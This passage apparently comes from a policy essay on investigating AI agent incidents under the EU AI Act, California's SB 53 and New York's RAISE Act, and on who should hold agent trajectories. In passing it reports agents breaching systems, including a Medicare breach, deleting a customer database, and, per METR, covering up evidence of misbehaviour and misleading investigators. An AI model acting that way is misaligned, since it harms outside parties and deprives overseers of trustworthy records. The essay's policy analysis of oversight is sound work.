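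These powers let the authority check compliance, but they do not amount to an accident investigation with a duty to publish its findings. They help only if the authority knows something went wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the reporting duty for general-purpose models depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company and copies its files may not clearly meet any of these conditions.

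This uncertainty may already have kept incidents from regulators. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach. LawAI recommends interpreting the reporting duty in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

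California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties for violations. But the required report can leave out most of what the trajectory contains. To get the full trajectory, the state would probably have to use its general investigative powers.

New York's RAISE Act created an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the act won't let the state monitor agents effectively, because it selects models by the money and computing power used to train them. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it works. They also want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, since the developer of an open model can't see what happens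 when someone else runs it.

Matias and Zhang add that the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. DIGIT may make this worse because it both receives incident reports and can act against the companies that file them. Aviation separates these roles between NASA, which receives confidential reports, and the regulator.

The deletion of the customer database would probably fall outside both state laws. The customer would have to rely on its contract or go to court, where a judge can order the operator to produce its records and restrict who may read them. Going to court is slow, and the customer would have to pay for it.

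### Independence and its costs

Outside control of the records can make people less candid. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if nobody can use the admission against them, but victims also need evidence. The US rules on accident reports suggest a reasonable compromise. Courts could examine the original trajectories but could not use confidential reports and interviews to prove liability. A company that destroyed records or lied to investigators would lose this protection.

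Trade secrets are harder to handle because they may help explain what caused the incident. The redaction at OpenAI concerned the training and use of the model that did most of the damage. Investigators should be able to see such material even if they can't publish it. Someone other than the operator should decide what stays secret, and the report should mark and explain each omission.

Transcripts of an attack can contain working exploits and passwords, which is a good reason to keep some records from the public. A publicly run archive of them would attract attackers, and the Medicare breach shows that an agent can get into a government system. A public body could hold only the hashes until an incident occurs, then demand the contents of the affected runs. This would also protect users' privacy better than routine collection, especially if investigators opened individual messages only when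 they had a reason.

Independence also costs money. The July investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits in six days. A public investigator would need its own computing budget and access to models from more than one developer. It would still need the operator's engineers to explain the system, but like the NTSB, it could take their help without letting them control the report.

Another reason to keep the records outside the company's systems is that the agents themselves may tamper with them. On 6 October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Matias and Zhang similarly argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise the problem. A custodian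 that let agents manage its archive would face the same risk.

Access by invitation is still developing. On 20 October, METR published an external review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Such reviews are valuable, but they depend on the company's consent, which is least certain after a damaging incident. Near misses seem best shared confidentially, with legal protection. When an agent harms people outside the company that runs it, a public investigator should be able to open the record and set the scope of the investigation. In the Hugging Face case, that investigator could have found out how OpenAI trained its agents to collaborate.
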